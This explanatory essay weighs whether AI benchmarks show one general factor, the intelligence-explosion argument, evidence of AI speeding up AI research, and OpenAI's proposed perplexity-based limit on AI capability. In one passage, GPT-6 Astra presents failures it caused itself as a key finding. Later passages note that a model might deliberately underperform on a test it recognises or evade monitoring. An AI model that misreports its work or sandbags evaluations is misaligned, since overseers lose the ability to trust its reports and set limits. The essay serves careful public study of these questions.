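Test scores can correlate without any single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent elements and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, which is well within the usual range for people, although nothing in this mind corresponds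 to general intelligence.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, that abilities may start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child who reads well gets more out of a maths textbook, for example, and maths may help with some kinds of reading. Suppose each of two abilities ends up at its natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. Even if the limits are independent, the abilities will correlate at 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55.

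All three explanations fit the same table of correlations, but they have different implications for enhancement. If g is something like processing speed, an implant that increased it would improve every kind of thinking. On Thomson's account, g is not a single thing that can be increased, so engineers would have to improve a large share of the elements one by one. If abilities help each other grow, improving one would also improve the rest, but by less. In the example with two abilities, raising the natural limit of reading by 10 points eventually raises reading by 11 points and maths by 3.3.

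Whichever explanation is right, g describes how people differ from one another. It gives no reason to think that the same dimension continues far beyond the human range.

### One factor in AI models

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated how similarly 17 benchmarks rank the models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a maths test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another maths test.

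*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. This nearly matches Epoch's finding. If one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance, a typical loading is about 0.87, and two benchmarks with that loading should correlate at 0.87², or about 0.75.

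Other studies found a weaker single factor, or several factors. Krakauer cites work by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which one factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect what the models had learned more than an ability to solve new problems. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These studies used different models and tasks, and the number of factors can depend on both.

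Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to AI models' scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captures about half the variance, much as it does in people's test scores. All the weights Epoch lists for it are positive, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research-level maths benchmark to 0.30 for a graduate science exam. These positive weights aren't additional evidence for a general ability, because any table of entirely positive correlations produces a first component with entirely positive weights.

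The second component was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and very hard maths. The analyst showed it to a colleague, who replied, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had worked hard on models that carry out long coding tasks, and the scores reflected this.

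### Is the factor weakening?

Krakauer asks whether models are becoming more specialised. He groups them into four periods and repeats the analysis within each. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and programming.

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
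| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. Krakauer interprets it as a sign that developers had stopped using one common method and that models' abilities were becoming less correlated.

This may be right, but the last figure is almost worthless as evidence. Random scores for four models would give a first component of roughly 60 per cent on average, because so few points always line up to some extent. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. Some of these benchmarks had also become too easy. If nearly every model scores between 90 and 95 per cent, the differences are mostly noise, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

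When Krakauer instead pools the models and adds them in order of release, the first component stays above 90 per cent. It peaks at 95.5 per cent in early 2024 and ends at 93.3 per cent, so any weakening is slight.

He also removes the general factor from scores on five benchmarks, the other four plus a graduate science exam, and looks at what is left. Seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores are negative, and the average is −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the method itself nearly guarantees that average. When all five benchmarks have about the same weight in the general factor, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition maths still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic still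 correlates with programming (0.53). With 19 models, this is a reasonable hint that there are two groups of skills.

### Why scores rise together

AI models get better at almost everything from one year to the next, so a sample that covers several years can make unrelated skills look closely connected. Similarly, children with larger feet know more words, because older children have both larger feet and larger vocabularies. Suppose two skills are independent among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points each, while the yearly averages of both rise together and have a standard deviation of 15 points. Across the whole sample, the skills will correlate at 15²/(15² + 5²), or 0.9.

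Epoch AI warns that including models of very different ability inflates its own correlations. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher than GPT-2 XL on almost any benchmark.

Krakauer tests whether time explains the general factor by subtracting from each model's score the score expected from its release date. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance falls from 90 to 77 per cent, so time accounts for part of the general factor, but most of it remains.

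Training budgets could explain some of what remains. Developers often release a large and a small model at about the same time. The large one has used more computing power and tends to do better on all kinds of tests, and correcting for the release date doesn't remove that difference. Similarly, rich cities tend to have better schools, parks and sewers than poor ones. A factor analysis of cities would find a strong general factor, but that wouldn't show that better sewers improve schools.

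People also choose the benchmarks. Most have answers that are easy to grade, and developers train their models to do well on the popular ones. A skill that nobody has thought to test cannot weaken the correlations. Even a test designed to be broad reflects its designers' choices. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology. The test leaves out government and real estate because Kan and colleagues expect the most advanced models to matter less there.

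Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at many of them because developers work on each one to meet customer demand. The history of AI offers examples of both. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else.

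In late 2025, Epoch's analyst treated Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Claude was exceptional at coding but not at advanced maths. By October 2026, Anthropic had published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This does not settle the question, because the company could have achieved it either by improving a general ability or by putting more work into maths.

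A better test would be a benchmark that resembles nothing in the training data. If the models that lead on other benchmarks also led on this one, that would suggest the general factor reflects an underlying ability. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell whether a benchmark is unlike its training data.

Forecasts of superintelligence depend heavily on the answer. In the deep world, models would go on to surpass people at tasks nobody had trained them for. In the contingent world, they could still surpass people at nearly everything, but someone would have to pay for each improvement, and progress would depend on continued investment.

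### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns a model's benchmark scores into one number. It assumes that the expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The table shows two imaginary benchmarks with *a* = 0.2.

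| Capability | Score when difficulty is 150 | Score when difficulty is 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% |
| 170 | 98% | 50% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easier benchmark barely distinguishes a model at 170 from one at 180, while the harder one separates them clearly. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results at once, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. This method can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if they have no useful benchmark in common, because models released in between share benchmarks with each of them.

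A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so AlphaZero would not have one. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the ratio between two scores means nothing. Epoch intends equal steps to represent equally impressive advances, such as going from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150, though this depends on the S-curve being the right shape. According to Epoch, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

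The scores are also less exact than they look. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1-mini 136.6, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 133.0 to 138.0. New results can change a model's score because Epoch refits all the scores together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts it at 166.

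Epoch also publishes versions of the index for single fields. In Lee's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. The maths score means that it does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. The gap between its maths and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, so by this measure its abilities look fairly even.

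### Adding people to the scale

When researchers try to put people on the same scale as AI models, a single number cannot represent both. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract visual puzzles and hardly better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. If every score rises with a single capability, whoever has more of it should do better on both the puzzles and the science questions.

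An extension of the index from August 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. The expected score is:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here c is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. Each θ is an ability, each a is how much the benchmark relies on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the AI models. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

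| Ability | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group of people |
| Agentic work (long tasks on a computer) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on the leading models |

On one set of graduate science questions, the best model scored 94.6 per cent, experts in the field scored 81.2 per cent, and skilled generalists scored 22 per cent, less than guessing would score. The researchers think this result reflects how much the models can recall across a field more than an ability to do science.

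Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a result. Repeated runs of the analysis disagreed about what the four abilities were until the researchers assumed, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently, and in those runs the leading models were still below average people on abstract puzzles. The four abilities are therefore not a discovery about the structure of minds, but a version with four was much better than a version with one at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

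Models can be very uneven by human standards and still show a strong general factor, because factor analysis starts by subtracting the average score on each test. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 94 on a science exam, and 10, 12 and 14 on a puzzle test that any child can do. Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variance. Each model is still far worse at the puzzles than at science, but subtracting the averages removes that gap because all three models share it.

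Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. People struggled to remember which boxes they had already opened, but scored nearly perfectly when they had a written history. The models were given the whole history, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures that contained no new information.

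The models also did better on text pattern puzzles than on picture ones, while people did better with pictures. For eight of the ten models, the tests' order of difficulty was either unrelated to the human order or roughly its reverse. Only 11 people took the box test. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well have closed some of these gaps. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a task people find easy will be easy for a model.

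### Two models with the same score

In October 2026, Epoch tested whether AI could do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65 per cent of these standards.

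Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier standards first. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set such a low output limit that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The test is somewhat stricter than it appears, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could do acceptably.

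In November, Epoch tested the next versions of both models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first on the capabilities index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent on average, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, both companies raised their index scores, but only Anthropic's model improved on its predecessor's average on Epoch's work tasks.

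Other measures differ on which model is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but is three points behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On Kan and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra comes first overall, though it is weak at software engineering. So, as with Navigator and Predictor, which of these two models is better depends on the task.

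The index is still useful when the differences between models are large, though like an exam average, it works poorly when they are small. It would correctly predict that either model is far better than GPT-5 at almost everything. But a superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually all intellectual work, and a model with a very high average could still fall short in several important kinds.

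Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, comes to a similar view from using the model. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies, but calls it "jagged" because it still fails at parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are now harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Such gaps are also harder to test with benchmarks, so any index made from benchmark scores is likely to miss some of them.

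## Whether intelligence can be raised without limit

If AI systems come to do almost all intellectual work better than people, they will also be better at designing AI systems. In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, each machine then designs a better one.

This reasoning requires only that machines can be ranked by intelligence, not that intelligence can be measured on a scale, but it leaves open how large the improvements are. Improvements can continue forever and still produce only a limited total gain. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than the original machine, the next is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the one before, but none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original.

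In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers fills this gap by explicitly assuming that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 25 steps, the latest machine is 1.1²⁵, or nearly 11, times as intelligent as people.

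He also requires a method that can be extended, because copying a human brain into a computer might produce a human-level AI without showing anyone how to build a better one. He accepts that returns might diminish or that intelligence might have a ceiling, but sees little reason to think the ceiling is close to the human level.

### How much depends on returns

A simple model shows what is at stake. Let I stand for intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that its growth rate depends on its current level:

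dI/dt = I^k

The exponent k measures the returns to intelligence. One unit of time is how long I would take to double if it kept growing at its starting rate. The equation has a different kind of solution for each of these values of k:

- k = 0.5 gives I = (1 + t/2)²
- k = 1 gives I = e^t, an exponential
- k = 2 gives I = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
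|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

With k = 0.5, each doubling of intelligence takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With k = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and with k = 2, each takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers's assumption corresponds to k = 1 if every design takes the same amount of time. If more intelligent machines also work faster, k is higher.

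Intelligence grows without limit in all three cases, even when growth is slow. A ceiling requires the growth rate to fall to zero, as it does in the S-curve that Modis prefers. So intelligence could grow without limit and never explode, or it could explode on the way to a distant ceiling.

The model also assumes that intelligence is a single number with meaningful distances between values. If k = 1 and a new measure, J, is defined as the natural logarithm of I, then J = t, and exponential growth becomes steady growth. If k = 2 and J is defined as 1 − 1/I, then J = t again, and the rise to infinity becomes steady progress towards a maximum of 1. Both new measures put every mind in the same order as the old one. Since intelligence has no agreed unit, nobody can say which measure is right, and whether intelligence "explodes" depends on which one is chosen.

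Chalmers anticipated some of this. He suggests that the argument would not need a general measure of intelligence if some capacity helped a system build successors with more of that capacity, and if abilities that people care about increased along with it.

Economists and forecasters often use computing efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new method needs to get the same result. This measure has a proper unit but is still hard to interpret. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run but a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. Part of what looks like better software would then come from bigger computers, and that part of the improvement would stop if the computers stopped growing. Davidson agrees that this counts against an intelligence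 explosion driven by software alone. He thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, but he is guessing, since the companies have not published the data.

### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, argued against the idea in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long. Most of what a scientist can do comes from language, books, instruments and colleagues, so a much better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. He points out that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and says that civilisation is designing one over generations.

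This is a good argument against the idea of a lone genius working in isolation, but it is less convincing about current AI, because models learn from much of what civilisation has written, use its software and run in many copies that can work together. Surroundings also don't fully explain intelligence, since a chimpanzee brought up in a physicist's house does not learn physics.

Chollet also argues that science already improves itself, because researchers use the knowledge and instruments of one generation to produce the next, yet its progress has not accelerated explosively. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judges that progress has been roughly steady. He doubts that physics advanced more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. As a field grows, the easy discoveries run out and researchers spend more effort keeping up with each other's work.

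Data on computer chips are better evidence for this than impressions of physics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping Moore's law going had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

However, the same figures can support the case for an explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4 doublings. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had been doing the research, so that twice as many transistors meant twice as much research, effort would have grown much faster than the problems got harder. In the simple model, k would have been well above 1. There was no explosion because people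 did the research, and improving chips does not increase the number of people.

AI could differ from earlier technologies in this respect because AI itself might do the research. But Moore's law is an unusually favourable case, and doubling the number of transistors, or anything else, may not double useful research. The argument shows only that a slowing science is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

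### Experiments and physics

Research is also limited by how long experiments take. A faster mind does not make a two-year clinical trial finish sooner. By Amdahl's law, if waiting for experiments takes up 30 per cent of a project, even an infinitely fast researcher can speed it up by a factor of only 3.3. The same applies to AI research, where the experiments are mostly training runs. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of comments by a pseudonymous forum user, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. A company that needed one such run for each new generation of models could produce at most four generations a year.

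The usual reply is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. They can test ideas on small models, run many experiments at once and avoid those that would not work. This raises the limit by an unknown amount, but could remove it only if theory can replace experiments altogether.

Some problems also have diminishing returns. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, the time it takes errors to double ten times. A further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days.

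Physics sets absolute limits on computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A current AI chip uses roughly 10⁻¹² joules for each arithmetic operation, about 300 million times as much, but each operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. Computers that never erased anything could in principle go below Landauer's minimum. Size also limits speed. A signal takes at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, so its parts could not work together quickly however fast each one was.

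In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Today's chips perform around 10¹⁵. If their speed kept doubling every 16 months, chips would reach Lloyd's bound in about 160 years. Nobody knows how to build anything close to such a machine, so growth would presumably stop long before that.

These bounds mean that the computing behind a mind cannot grow without limit, so the infinity in the simple model is wrong. But they still leave enormous room above the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, so they offer little reassurance to anyone worried about the first few doublings.

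### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Evidence from inside AI companies began to appear in 2026. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measures how much its researchers use AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

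Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeeded at 79 per cent of training-run checks but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users.

Agents ran for an average of 5.7 working days per researcher per day. That is a lot of activity, but it doesn't measure progress. OpenAI made the same point in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It expected overall progress to be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggested, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort, roughly as Amdahl's law predicts. It named computing power as another bottleneck. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

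People may not do the planning for much longer, though. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said the company's Codex agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

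Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, about twice the earlier pace. If the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The main question is whether the speedup compounds. A single doubling of speed is consistent with any value of k, but an explosion requires speed to keep rising, with each increase arriving sooner than the last. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. So each company has sped up once, and the frontier is not advancing four times as fast as before. The likely cause at OpenAI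 was reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful answers). Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. Progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth did not, perhaps because that measure allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. This does not rule out METR's explanation for Anthropic, but a one-time gain from a new technique would look much the same in the data as the start of a feedback loop.

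### The break in pretraining loss

The most striking acceleration appears in a different measure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gave the fragment that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that fragment is −ln p. Averaged over many fragments, this gives:

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

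A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss at the time of GPT-3.5 was about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training.

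In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

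This might be AI improving AI, but gw offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research produced results all at once, and the company had computing power to spare. If this explanation is right, the steep part of the line comes from that backlog of research, and the line should flatten again. More data points over the next year would help to decide between the two explanations.

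Earlier gains in pretraining came more from better data than from better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was at least thousands of times smaller than a leading company's training run, so the ratio may not hold at that scale. If it does, an AI that was brilliant at designing neural networks would be working on the smaller part of the problem, unless it was equally good at finding and filtering data.

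The break in the loss does not appear in broader measures. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR bends in early 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that improving this skill can raise test scores while barely changing the loss.

One measure of AI progress accelerated several-fold in 2026, while two others stayed on trend. Putting these measures into the growth model would give different values of k for the same AI models over the same months.

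Loss also cannot fall forever. If it kept falling by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years, and the model would then predict every fragment of OpenAI's code with certainty. This is impossible, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable. Loss must level off somewhere above zero, even if models go on improving in other ways.

### A speed limit for intelligence

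On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which is also used to track AI progress.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to compress data. Compressing and predicting are equivalent, because a good predictor can save space by giving likely words short codes. A word with a probability of one half needs 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs 10. Understanding a proof helps a system predict its next line.

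Under the proposal, companies would not take their models past an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity has advantages as a measure for setting that limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy. It also registers improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss.

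The main danger is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a call centre notices that its best staff finish calls quickly, and starts paying bonuses for short calls. The average call falls from eight minutes to four because some staff hang up on difficult customers. Those customers have to ring three times and spend 12 minutes on the phone instead of eight, so short calls are no longer a sign of good service.

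Under a speed limit, by contrast, a company would want its model to score below its real ability, or would want to improve the model in ways that the score does not measure.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes Pachocki's openness in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes them.

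Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

The measure is also easy to game. Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to raise the loss without weakening the finished model.

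A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's experience suggests that companies redirect their resources when they face a restriction. In August 2026 it tightened security for work on its Astra model. The following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models for the affected kind of training fell by a further 59 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

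Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores overall. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and Epoch AI's top score would still rise by about 7 points a year. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve. But halving the pace would still give safety researchers more time, so the estimate is more a reason not to rely on a perplexity limit alone than a reason to reject one.

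Even within pretraining, a better (lower) perplexity does not guarantee a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 gets every question right, but its perplexity is about 1.8. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on 80 per cent of questions and 0.45 on the rest. Its perplexity is about 1.2, although it gets a fifth of the questions wrong. In practice perplexity and accuracy usually improve together, but a limit must also hold in cases where they don't.

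A common limit would be hard even to define. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic are not comparable. Companies also divide text into fragments differently, which changes the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, replies that this is acceptable at first, because the most useful information is how perplexity changes between models from the same company. Those changes would let a company set its own limits, but would not let rivals check that they had agreed to the same limit.

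Perplexity is a particularly odd way to measure how far AI exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next fragment of text than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years before it could do most of their work. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when OpenAI's loss figure reached about 0.76, but nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

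Kaplan would rather track several things alongside loss: the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, and a company would find it harder to hide progress on all of them at once. But a finished model might deliberately do badly on a test it recognises, which is less of a worry with a raw pretrained model that only predicts text. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are also still imprecise. METR's interval for Anthropic includes both a modest improvement and nearly a tripling.

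Any of these measures would be more trustworthy if someone other than the company applied it, because a company that designs and scores its own test can stay under almost any limit. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks.
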